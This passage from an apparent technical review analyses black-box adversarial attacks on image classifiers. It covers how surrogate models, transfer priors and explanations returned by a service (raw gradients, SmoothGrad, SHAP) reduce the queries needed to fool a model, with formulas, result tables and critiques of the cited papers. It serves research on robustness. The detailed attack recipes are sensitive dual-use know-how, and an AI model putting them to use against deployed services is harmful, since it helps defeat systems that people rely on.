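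Success is harder to define for a model that describes images than for a classifier. Suppose the attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat on a sofa to resemble a dog on a beach, and the model describes "a small furry animal lying on sand". By the standards used for classifiers, this fails as a targeted attack because the description doesn't mention a dog, but it arguably succeeds as an untargeted one because the description no longer mentions a cat. An evaluator who looks for matching keywords might count "sand" as a success. If the evaluator instead uses another model to rate how similar the output is to the target description, the success rate depends on the threshold they choose.

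A very high success rate on a commercial vision-language model is therefore compatible with the low targeted success rates on image classifiers. To compare the two, an evaluator could ask the model to choose one label from a fixed list, and count only the photographs it labelled correctly before the attack. When the model writes free descriptions, the evaluator should also check how often the original photograph passes the same test. If descriptions of the unperturbed cat photograph already match those of the dog picture one time in ten, because both mention an animal, those matches are not due to the attack.

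## How far can a surrogate model reduce the number of queries?

A transferred example that fails uses one query, but its perturbation may still have moved the image much of the way to the target's decision boundary. Hybrid attacks can build on this partial success by starting a search from the failed example, concentrating their trial directions around the surrogate's gradient, or searching among the perturbations that different mixtures of surrogates produce.

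### Starting from a transferred example

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* tests the simplest combination. The attacker runs a gradient attack on several surrogates at once and sends the resulting image to the target. If the image fools the target, the attack ends after one query. Otherwise AutoZOOM or NES continues from that image, with the perturbation bound still centred on the original photograph.

The targeted attacks below tried to make the target model predict the class to which it had assigned the lowest probability. Queries per success is the total number of queries, including those on failed images, divided by the number of successes. Each arrow goes from the result with the ordinary starting point to the result with the transferred one.

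| Dataset | Direct transfer | Attack | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 91.3% → 98.9% | 1,610 → 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 92.9% → 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 95.4% → 98.0% | 44,354 → 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 100% → 100% | 18,797 → 14,430 |

Direct transfers explain only part of the saving. On the CIFAR-10 images where transfer failed, the better starting point still cut AutoZOOM's queries from 2,143 to 781. On ImageNet almost nothing transferred directly, so nearly all of NES's 23% saving came from the starting point. NES still needed 14,430 queries there, far more than a tight budget allows.

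The paper also lets the attacker choose which images to attack. The first query for each image returns the target's scores for the transferred example, and images that are already close to being misclassified tend to need few further queries. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, finding ten more adversarial examples took 1,248 queries when the attacker started with the images closest to an error, compared with 26,336 in random order. This ordering doesn't help an attacker who needs to change a particular image.

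A third idea, retraining the surrogates on the labels that the attack collects, gave mixed results. It reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed on MNIST from 282 to 194 but increased it on CIFAR-10 from 276 to 459. The direct transfer rate on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 65.6% to 19.7%. The paper's tentative explanation is that the collected images are near-copies of a few photographs and therefore make poor training data.

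### Biasing the trial directions

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* did not try to combine the gradients of surrogate and target, because they were almost orthogonal on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as earlier researchers had found on ImageNet. On ImageNet, though, an almost orthogonal surrogate gradient can still be useful. A surrogate gradient whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.03 is more accurate than an estimate from 50 random directions, which has a cosine of 0.018. On CIFAR-10, a cosine of 0.03 would be worth little, because 50 random directions give 0.13.

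Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use such weak similarities. Their method, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), scales the surrogate's gradient to a vector v of length 1 and draws q trial directions

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · wᵢ,

where each wᵢ is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else. The gradient estimate has the same form as in NES, but with one-sided differences:

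ĝ = (1/q) Σ [(L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)) / σ] · uᵢ.

Each direction takes one query, because all of them share the value L(x).

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's true gradient. For n input values it is 0 if α² ≤ 1/(n + 2q − 2) and 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(n + 2q − 2). In between, Cheng and colleagues derive

λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(n + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²nq − α⁴n(n + 2q − 2) − 1).

With n = 150,528 and q = 50, this gives:

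| Cosine α | Best weight λ* |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 0.026 or more | 1 |

P-RGF's weight on the surrogate's gradient rises sharply towards 1 once that gradient is clearly a better guide than 50 random directions. P-RGF then steps along the surrogate's gradient and skips the 50 queries.

The attacker doesn't know α, but can estimate it with few queries. They measure the slope of the loss along v with one query, then divide it by the length of the gradient to get α. A handful of random directions is enough to estimate the length, because the average squared slope along a random direction is ‖g‖²/n. Cheng and colleagues use ten directions and refresh the estimate every ten steps. If α is negative, they reverse v.

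The attacks were run on three networks, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a limit of 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 bound of √(0.001·n), or 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image. The figures are mean query counts for successful untargeted attacks. Success rates were between 96.5% and 100%, so excluding failures hardly distorts the comparison.

| Target and search space | No surrogate | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05 | Best λ |
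|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all pixels | 673 | 635 | 511 | 265 |
| VGG-16, all pixels | 749 | 710 | 624 | 331 |
| Inception-v3, all pixels | 1,309 | 1,119 | 1,021 | 745 |
| ResNet-50, tiles | 429 | 552 | 379 | 232 |
| VGG-16, tiles | 372 | 634 | 359 | 250 |
| Inception-v3, tiles | 910 | 1,047 | 754 | 649 |

Estimating the weight λ matters as much as having the surrogate. In the smaller space of tiles, every attack needed more queries with λ fixed at 0.5 than with no surrogate. No fixed value can suit a whole attack, because the surrogate's gradient is most useful in the first steps and then becomes less similar to the target's.

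P-RGF could get a better gradient estimate from the same number of queries. Every trial direction mixes v with a random part, so the slope along v adds noise to the estimate of the rest of the gradient. For α = 0.02, the best mixture gives a cosine of about 0.022 with the true gradient. An attack could instead use one query on v alone and 49 on random directions orthogonal to v and to one another, then weight each direction by its measured slope. This would give a cosine of √(0.02² + 49/150,528) ≈ 0.027.

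### Searching over mixtures of surrogates

Other attacks use surrogates to choose a smaller space to search. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes several of them. The most extreme is BASES, which Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. It searches over only 20 numbers, the weights of 20 surrogates:

1. Give all surrogates equal weight, compute the perturbation that minimises their weighted loss within the bound, and query the target.
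2. If the attack fails, pick one surrogate, raise its weight in one copy of the list and lower it in another, and rescale both lists to add up to 1.
3. Compute a new perturbation for each list, query the target with both, and keep the better one.
4. Repeat with the next surrogate until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

The comparison used targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255. TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates and searches over the generator's compressed code, while GFCS uses the surrogates' gradients as search directions. Both could use up to 500 queries per image, and BASES could use up to 50. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

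| Attack | Numbers to search | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2%, 92 | 90.5%, 70 | 85.1%, 100 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1%, 101 | 95.2%, 76 | 92.9%, 86 |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 99.7%, 1.8 |

P-RGF had a success rate of almost 0% in the same targeted test, so its savings in untargeted attacks don't carry over to targeted ones at small budgets.

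Much of BASES's success comes from its first query, before any search. On VGG-19, that query, which weights the surrogates equally, succeeded on 54% of 100 images, and the search raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The ensemble also contained models closely related to every target in the table: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, two other DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. All came from the same software library and were trained on the same 1,000 classes. These conditions are about as favourable as a transfer attack can get. The search can only reach perturbations that some mixture of the surrogates would produce, and its success rate was clearly lower with four surrogates than with 20.

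Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose labels and training data they did not know. With an ℓ∞ bound of 12/255, they changed the top label on 91% of 100 images, using 2.9 queries on average. This is strong evidence that a large ensemble transfers beyond its own classes, although changes between overlapping labels counted as successes. The main drawback of BASES is the computation it requires. With 20 surrogates, preparing one query took 18 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, so 50 queries would take 15 minutes.

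### When the target returns only labels

Without scores, BASES can't determine which weights are better. Cai and colleagues therefore ran it on VGG-19 as a stand-in, stored the images it produced and sent them to the real target in order until one worked. This fooled five other convolutional networks on nearly all of 100 images. The target's outputs never influence the next image, so this version is a series of transfer attempts rather than a search.

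*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) combines a surrogate's gradients with the target's answers to queries. Its attack, SQBA, takes one step along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, then moves back towards the original image until it meets the target's decision boundary. To move along the boundary, it computes surrogate gradients at several points between the original and adversarial images and follows the one that leads to the closest new adversarial example. When this stops helping, it switches to HopSkipJump's random probes.

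A perturbation counted as valid if its ℓ2 norm was at most 10% of the original image's. For a 224 by 224 image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, the limit is 19.4, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.05. The table compares the best of four earlier label-only attacks with SQBA, using the better of SQBA's two surrogates at each budget.

| Target | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
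|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% → 38.4% | 10.5% → 52.1% | 60.5% → 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 (CIFAR-10) | 26.8% → 72.0% | 32.0% → 83.6% | 85.6% → 97.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 (ImageNet) | 5.5% → 33.8% | 7.5% → 38.2% | 24.6% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 11.4% → 65.5% | 13.6% → 69.2% | 40.8% → 80.9% |

Park and colleagues summarise this as about five times the baselines' success at 100 and 250 queries. That holds for three of the four targets, but on MobileNet-V2 the factor is below three. By 1,000 queries, the factor has shrunk to between 1.1 and 2.2. The surrogate therefore helps most at the start, when an attack without one has little information about the target. The comparison includes no pure transfer attack, so it is unclear how much of the early success comes from the starting image alone. It also leaves out RayS, the strongest label-only attack available in 2020.

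However, using a surrogate doesn't guarantee a high success rate with few queries. Biased Boundary Attack, one of the four baselines, also uses one but succeeded on only 3.0% of the ResNet-18 images at 100 queries.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds surrogates to Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction with the shortest distance g to the decision boundary. The attacker needs the surrogate's gradient of g, but can't differentiate through the binary search that computes g. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's margin, taken at the point where the search direction crosses the surrogate's boundary. In a targeted attack, that direction may never reach the target class on the surrogate, so the attacker has to pick a substitute class for the surrogate.

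Their simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's gradient as one more of Sign-OPT's trial directions, with the same weight as the rest. Ma and colleagues derive the expected cosine between the resulting estimate and the true gradient. With one surrogate it is close to

[|α| + (q − 1) · √(1 − α²) · √(2/(πn))] / √q.

For 200 directions and n = 150,528, this gives a cosine of 0.029 if the surrogate is useless (α = 0) and 0.036 if α is 0.1. In the second case, following the surrogate alone would be much better, with a cosine of 0.1. Equal weights make a bad surrogate nearly harmless but make little use of a good one. The second method, Prior-OPT, therefore uses slightly more queries to weight each surrogate by its measured quality. Ma and colleagues report that their approach outperforms 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

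### When the surrogate points the wrong way

A two-pixel image illustrates how a surrogate can mislead an attack. The target's margin is 0.35, and it falls by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and by 4 for each unit added to the second. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be at most 0.1. The surrogate has the right magnitudes but the wrong sign for the second pixel, so its direction is (0.6, −0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two directions is −0.28.

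| Direction | Change in the pixels | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's | +0.06, −0.08 | 0.49 |
| Opposite of the surrogate's | −0.06, +0.08 | 0.21 |
| Equal mix of the surrogate's and the true one | +0.10, 0 | 0.05 |
| True | +0.06, +0.08 | −0.15 |

In the first row, a pure transfer attack ends further from success than it began. One query lets the attacker detect this and reverse direction, but that isn't enough to succeed either. Mixing in the surrogate's gradient at a fixed weight makes even a perfect gradient estimate worse.

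The attacker can recover the true direction by measuring how the margin changes along both the surrogate's direction, (0.6, −0.8), and the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, 0.6). The margin rises by 1.4 per unit along the first and falls by 4.8 per unit along the second. Multiplying each direction by its measured fall (−1.4 for the first, because the margin rises) and adding the results gives −1.4 × (0.6, −0.8) + 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3, 4), which is exactly the true direction.

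In an image with 150,528 values, a bad surrogate's gradient is more likely to be unrelated to the target's gradient than to point the wrong way. If α is 0 and P-RGF still uses λ = 0.5, half the squared length of every trial direction is wasted, and the attack needs about twice as many queries for an equally accurate gradient estimate. A bad starting image is harder to guard against, because the attacker would have to run the search from the original image as well to find out that it was the better start. When AutoZOOM was used against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the original was the better start for 269 of 1,000 images.

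A surrogate still helps when its architecture differs from the target's, but it helps less. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on all pixels, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate saved 61% of queries against ResNet-50, 56% against VGG-16 and 43% against Inception-v3. The stored BASES images did worst against ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, when only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer. The first image fooled it in 18% of cases, and the whole series did in 63%.

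Adversarially training the surrogate makes a bigger difference. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* compared three ordinary surrogates with two adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, measuring how many queries each saved AutoZOOM relative to starting from the original image.

| Target | Ordinary surrogates: transfer, saving | Robust surrogates: transfer, saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6%, 77.1% | 18.4%, 35.7% |
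| Adversarially trained | 10.1%, 3.8% | 40.7%, 20.5% |

Using all five surrogates together didn't combine their strengths. The transfer rate was 63.5% to the ordinary target and only 9.5% to the robust one, probably because the attack lowers the total loss most easily by fooling the ordinary surrogates. An attacker with several photographs could instead try each set of surrogates on the first few and keep the set that transfers best.

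SQBA shows the same weakness. Using ordinary networks as surrogates, it succeeded on 22.5% of images at 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, while HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 22.1%.

### Training a surrogate around one photograph

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can build one for the image being attacked. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) do this in *Contract And Conquer* and prove that, under certain assumptions, the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds.

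The attacker selects the 299 images closest to the photograph from 10,000 random ones, asks the target to classify these and the photograph (300 images in total), and trains a small surrogate network on the answers. The attacker then repeatedly finds an adversarial example for the surrogate and sends it to the target. Each time the target isn't fooled, the attacker adds the image and the target's answer to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and restricts the next search to a smaller region around the failed image. The region's radius is at most t times the length of the last move, where t is slightly below 1.

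The proof makes three assumptions:

- The surrogate reproduces the target's answer on every training image, with a gap of more than 2c between its two highest scores.
- No score of the surrogate changes by more than K per unit of ℓ∞ distance.
- The attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round.

Suppose c is 0.1 and K is 4. Then none of the surrogate's scores can change by more than 0.1 within 0.025 of a training image, so its predicted class can't change within that distance. Once the search radius is below 0.025, the surrogate must therefore assign the new example the same class as the previous one. This is also the class the target assigned to the previous example. By the third assumption this class is wrong, so the previous example had already fooled the target.

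For an initial radius R, this point comes after about ln(KR/c)/ln(1/t) rounds. Chistyakova and Pautov set R = 0.125 and t = 0.99 but don't report c or K, so their guarantee doesn't specify a number of queries. With c = 0.1, it would take about 250 rounds if K = 10 and about 480 if K = 100. At one query per round, plus 300 for the initial training, the total would be about 550 or 780 queries. The implementation prepares ten examples per round, which could multiply the number of queries used in the rounds by ten.

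The guarantee depends mainly on the third assumption. If the target has no adversarial example within the radius R, every query returns the correct label, and the surrogate eventually has to give that label throughout the shrinking search region. The attack on the surrogate then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. So the theorem can't establish in advance that a given classifier is vulnerable. It shows that the attack on the target must eventually succeed if the attack on the surrogate keeps succeeding. Chistyakova and Pautov call the assumptions verifiable in practice, but list weakening the third as future work.

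The experiments hardly test the guarantee. Most had a budget of 500 queries, of which 300 went into the initial training. The remaining 200 allow about 20 rounds of ten examples. At a factor of 0.99 per round, the guarantee only ensures that the search radius shrinks to 82% of its original size.

Using only predicted labels, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 100 ImageNet images. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best of the four other attacks. This average exceeds the initial radius of 0.125, so some of the adversarial images must lie outside the region that the theorem covers, perhaps because each search starts from a randomly shifted copy of the photograph. The average is also about three times the bound of 0.05 at which ADBA, in a separate experiment, fooled ResNet-50 on most images within 500 queries without a surrogate.

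## What does an attacker gain when the service returns explanations?

A returned explanation comes from the target model itself, whereas a surrogate's gradient only approximates the target's. How much the attacker gains depends mainly on the kind of explanation. If the service returns a raw gradient, the attacker gets directly what other attackers use thousands of queries to estimate. A coarse heat map shows which parts of the image matter, but not which way to change any pixel.

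Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, compared six kinds on one classifier:

| Explanation | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class's score changes with each pixel value |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over several noisy copies of the image |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by how far each pixel moved |
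| Guided backpropagation | A gradient computation that discards negative signals on the way back through the network |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse heat map of influential regions, taken from a late layer of the network |
| LIME | One weight for each patch of the image |

One paper presents three attacks on a service that returns an explanation with every prediction. The attacks differ because an attacker has to use explanations that resemble the gradient differently from those that don't.

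### The explanation as a search direction

The simplest attack mixes the explanation into the random directions of NES. Each trial direction is

z = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · e,

where u is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and e is the explanation, scaled to length 1. At λ = 1 the attack ignores the explanation, and at λ = 0 it uses nothing else. (P-RGF mixes in a surrogate's gradient in much the same way, but there λ is the weight on the surrogate, so its meaning is reversed.) The attacker then uses B such directions to estimate the gradient as in NES.

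Let g be the true gradient and θ its angle to e. Averaged over many draws, the estimate is

λg + (1 − λ)(g·e)e.

The term λg points the right way. The other term keeps only the part of g that lies along e. The estimate therefore loses a fraction 1 − λ of everything in g that is at right angles to the explanation, and its squared bias is

(1 − λ)² · ‖g‖² · (1 − cos²θ).

If the explanation points exactly along the gradient, cos θ is 1 and the bias is zero. Otherwise some bias remains however many queries the attacker makes, because extra queries only bring the estimate closer to its average.

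The variance comes from the random numbers in u, so it falls as λ falls. Quan and colleagues derive

(1/B) · [λ²(n + 1)‖g‖² + 4λ(1 − λ)(g·e)²],

where n is the number of input values. At λ = 1 this is the variance of an unguided estimate, and at λ = 0 it is zero, since every trial direction is then the same. Between these two values the formula is too small because the derivation omits a term. The slope along e multiplies the whole random vector u, whose squared length is about n, so the second part of the bracket should be λ(1 − λ)[‖g‖² + (n + 2)(g·e)²]. The corrected variance still falls steadily with λ, as the paper argues.

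The table applies the corrected formula to a 224 by 224 colour image, with 50 trial directions and an explanation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.5. The last column gives the typical cosine between the resulting estimate and the true gradient.

| λ | Variance ÷ ‖g‖² | Squared bias ÷ ‖g‖² | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,011 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 2,506 | 0.0075 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 941 | 0.19 | 0.020 |
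| 0.1 | 98 | 0.61 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.500 |

Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 removes 97% of the variance but less than doubles the cosine. The random vector u has a length of about 388 and the explanation a length of 1, so the explanation hardly affects the trial directions until λ is almost zero.

Quan and colleagues set λ to 0.9 in their experiments. By this calculation, the explanation should make no visible difference at that value, but it made a large one, probably because of the scale of the random numbers. The method allows any variance, the analysis sets it to 1 "without loss of generality", and the paper doesn't give the value used in the experiments. If the variance is 1/n, u is about as long as e. At λ = 0.9, the same 100 queries then give an estimate with a cosine of 0.46, and more queries raise it to 0.5 but no further. The attack is in effect following the explanation instead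 of estimating the gradient. So the scale does matter, and the bias can be far larger than the 0.0075 in the table.

### Explanations without signs

A saliency map that shows only absolute values does not give an attacker a useful direction for perturbing the image. About half its signs are wrong, so in a large image it is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

It still shows where the gradient is large. The second attack uses the map to scale the random numbers, pixel by pixel:

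z = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · |e| ⊙ u,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Pixels with large attributions get larger trial changes, but the sign of each change remains random and the queries have to determine it.

A simple case shows what this can save. Suppose the gradient's values follow a bell curve, and the attacker scales every random number by the exact size of the gradient at that pixel. The expected squared cosine between a trial direction and the gradient then triples, from 1/n to 3/n. Fifty directions give a cosine of about 0.032 instead of 0.018, so the attacker needs a third as many queries for the same accuracy. A gradient concentrated in fewer pixels would save more. This agrees well with the experiments, in which Quan and colleagues report a three- to fivefold saving with scores and a twofold one with labels for the three gradient-like explanations. (If they had scaled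 |e| to length 1 and used λ = 0.9, a typical pixel's trial change would have grown by less than 0.1%, so they presumably used a larger scale here too.)

The paper also proves that, among distributions that treat pixels independently, this scaling gives the one closest to the search distribution of an attacker who knows the signs. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The proof doesn't establish how close the two distributions are, and it assumes that the two terms of z use separate random numbers, whereas the formula uses the same u in both.

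### Training a surrogate to give the same explanation

Some explanations carry signs but differ too much from the gradient to serve as a direction. For these, the attacker fine-tunes a surrogate to match the target in two respects, minimising

L_pred + α · ‖e − ẽ‖,

where L_pred penalises the surrogate for predicting a different label, e is the target's explanation, ẽ is the surrogate's explanation of the same image, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The surrogate's own gradient then guides the search.

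A Grad-CAM map may highlight a cat's head without showing how to change the pixels there. An attacker can train a surrogate to reproduce the map as well as the label, then compute the surrogate's gradient at every pixel. Many networks could produce the right label from the background, but one that also reproduces the map has to rely on the head. To train the surrogate this way, the attacker must know which explanation method the service uses and be able to differentiate through it. This rules out LIME, whose weights come from a separate fit to many altered images.

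### What the attacks achieved

The target was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. With scores, the attack was untargeted and had an ℓ2 bound of 1.25, about a tenth of the bound in the P-RGF experiments. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by less than one step on the scale of 0 to 255. With labels only, the attack was targeted, started from an image of the chosen class and had a bound of 12.5. The figures are percentage success rates at each query budget.

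| Explanation and use | Scores: 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Labels: 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 10 | 20 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 18.6 |
| Gradient, direction | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Gradient, scale | 10.0 | 23.3 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 55.9 |
| Gradient, surrogate | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 46.6 |
| SmoothGrad, direction | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
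| SmoothGrad, scale | 17.7 | 27.1 | 48.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 32.2 |
| SmoothGrad, surrogate | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients, direction | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 57.6 | 76.3 |
| Integrated gradients, scale | 6.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients, surrogate | 11.7 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 33.9 |

The paper reports a sample of 100 correctly classified images, but most of its percentages are multiples of 1/30 in the experiments with scores and of 1/59 in those with labels, so the actual sample sizes were probably 30 and 59. On 30 images, 76.7% is 23 successes, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The difference between 2 and 23 successes is too large to be chance, but 20% and 23.3% differ by only one image.

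An attacker with the raw gradient succeeds far more often at 1,000 queries than an attacker without an explanation does at 8,000, whether the service returns scores or only labels. The label-only result is more troubling, because a service that hides its scores as a precaution more than undoes that precaution by returning a gradient with the label. In this experiment, the gradient also helped far more than surrogate models did. QEBA, a label-only attack that uses the gradients of five surrogates, one of them another ResNet-50, succeeded on 1.7% of images at 1,000 queries and 39.0% at 8,000.

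### Why some of the gains stall

When the service returns scores, an attack that follows integrated gradients fools the classifier on 23.3% of images after 1,000 queries and on the same share after 8,000. The attack without an explanation has reached 20% by 8,000 queries and is still improving.

The bias causes this stall. On a linear margin, as before, the attack reaches only errors within cε, where c is the cosine between the attack's direction and the best direction. Once the estimate settles on the explanation, c stops rising, so the attack succeeds only on images with an error within that distance. The stall also supports the guess about scale. If the random numbers had a variance of 1, the estimate would still point mainly along the true gradient on average, and success would keep rising with the budget.

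Integrated gradients are a poor direction for an attack partly because the method's last step multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline image. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the classifier would respond to brightening it.

With labels, the same explanation reaches 76.3% and shows no such ceiling. The bound there is ten times as loose, so a much less accurate direction is enough. The two halves of the table also differ in the goal and the starting image, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributes.

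Quan and colleagues summarise the gain as a tenfold reduction in queries for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. That is fair if the attacker needs a success rate of only about 20%. When the service returns scores, however, following integrated gradients never reaches 50%, so it saves no queries for an attacker who needs that rate. The paper's advice to use SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as directions also suits the label-only setting better than the setting with scores. With scores, training a surrogate on SmoothGrad more than doubles the success rate at every budget. Even the absolute SmoothGrad map, used as a scale, does much better at a large budget of 8,000 queries than the signed map used as a direction.

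A better remedy is to adjust the weight on the explanation during the attack, as P-RGF does for a surrogate. With the integrated gradients as its prior, P-RGF succeeded on 20.0% of images at 1,000 queries and 33.3% at 8,000. Its success rate started slightly lower but did not stall.

The remaining explanations help less. Using Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation as a direction was worse than using no explanation, and using them as a scale helped little. They were useful only for training a surrogate, which made the score-based attack two to three times as efficient. LIME could be used only as a scale and also helped little, probably because it gives a whole patch one weight and so can't distinguish between neighbouring pixels.

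### A returned gradient is almost white-box access

A service that returns the raw gradient with each prediction gives the attacker the gradient that a white-box attack would compute from the model's parameters, but only for the image queried.

In the earlier example of the two-pixel image with a margin of 0.35, the surrogate had the wrong sign for the second pixel. If the service returned the gradient of the margin, −3 and −4, the attacker would raise the pixels by 0.06 and 0.08. The attack would take two queries, one to get the gradient and one to submit the altered image.

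A real network isn't linear, so the attacker needs several steps, each with a fresh gradient. The ten-step attack I-FGSM would take ten queries for gradients and one to submit the final image. In the transfer benchmark, ten such steps on ResNet-50's own gradients fooled the model on 99.6% of images, though at a much looser bound than in this experiment. The 76.7% at 1,000 queries therefore probably understates how much a raw gradient helps an attacker. The mixed search uses most of those queries to measure slopes along random directions, even though it already has the gradient.

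This still falls short of true white-box access, because every gradient uses part of the query budget and the attacker can't run thousands of steps offline. The service may also explain only the predicted class. Quan and colleagues define the explanation from that class's raw score, before the network converts its scores to probabilities, which can mislead an attacker. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for cat and 4 for dog. One change lowers them to 3.0 and 2.1, and another turns them into 4.4 and 4.6. An attacker following the gradient of the cat score would favour the first change, because it lowers that score more, but only the second changes the prediction to dog. An attacker who can also request an explanation for "dog" can subtract one gradient from the other to get the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

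### Repairing another attack with SHAP

Most returned attributions are not gradients. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *EG-Booster*, use SHAP, whose weights show whether each pixel's value in the original image counts for or against the correct class. Their method starts from the output of another attack, successful or not, and revises it in two stages:

1. For each pixel value with a negative weight, restore the original. If the image was already fooling the classifier and this would correct the label, put the change back.
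2. If the image still doesn't fool the classifier, go through the values with positive weights and add a random change to each, shrinking it if necessary to stay within the perturbation bound. Stop as soon as the label changes.

The reasoning is that the attacker should change pixels that count towards "cat" and leave alone those that already count against it. Amich and Eshete add that undoing needless changes leaves more room for useful ones. This is true under an ℓ2 bound, which limits the combined change across all pixels, but not under an ℓ∞ bound, which limits each pixel separately.

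All three experiments that the paper classes as black-box used an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3:

| Target | Original attack | Alone | With EG-Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Momentum | 41.34% | 79.08% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 14.04% | 28.87% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | SPSA (random directions) | 10.80% | 23.46% |

The success rate roughly doubles each time, and the revised images have 5% fewer altered values on MNIST and 36% and 42% fewer on CIFAR-10. The results also hardly vary between runs, even though SHAP's ranking of the top features does. EG-Booster uses only the signs of the weights, which are more stable than their sizes.

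However, the original attacks were surprisingly weak. HopSkipJump reached only 14.04%, even with a bound of 0.3, six times the 0.05 common elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 13.6% of its test images without any attack. Amich and Eshete measure success against the whole test set, so if those errors count, HopSkipJump added almost nothing to the error rate and EG-Booster's 28.87% includes about 14 points of ordinary mistakes. The momentum attack also needs gradients, so it is black-box only when it runs on a surrogate.

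The comparison also gives EG-Booster extra queries, because it checks the label each time it restores or changes a single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if half the weights are positive, an image on which the attack keeps failing could take about 1,500 additional queries. HopSkipJump's settings (64 rounds, starting at 100 probes per round) already imply at least 6,400. The paper reports running times (27 seconds per image on average for the CIFAR-10 network) but no query totals, so the success rate at a fixed query budget can't be calculated.

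It is also unclear whether EG-Booster's gains come from SHAP. The SHAP weights determine which pixels to change, but each change is random, and on a linear classifier a random change raises the margin as often as it lowers it. With only labels available, EG-Booster also keeps the changes that hinder the attack. The paper doesn't compare EG-Booster with a version that picks pixels at random and makes the same number of queries, which would show what the weights contribute.

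### Swapping important pixels

Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, replace the important pixels of one image with those of another. The attacker obtains SHAP attributions for the original image and for several images of a different class, and selects as the donor the one with the highest single attribution. The K most important pixels of the original then receive the values of the K most important pixels of the donor, in order of rank:

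x′ = x − α · δₓ + β · δ_d.

Here δₓ holds the original's values at its K most important pixels and zeros elsewhere, and δ_d does the same for the donor. With α and β both equal to 1, this is a plain substitution. Larger values amplify it. (The paper's description puts the donor's values in the original's important positions. Taken literally, the formula adds them at the donor's own positions and could alter up to 2K pixels.)

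On CIFAR-10 with K = 1, the attack changed the label of 10.30% of images without amplification and 79.62% with α = 100. Vu and colleagues conclude that changing one pixel is often enough and hard to see.

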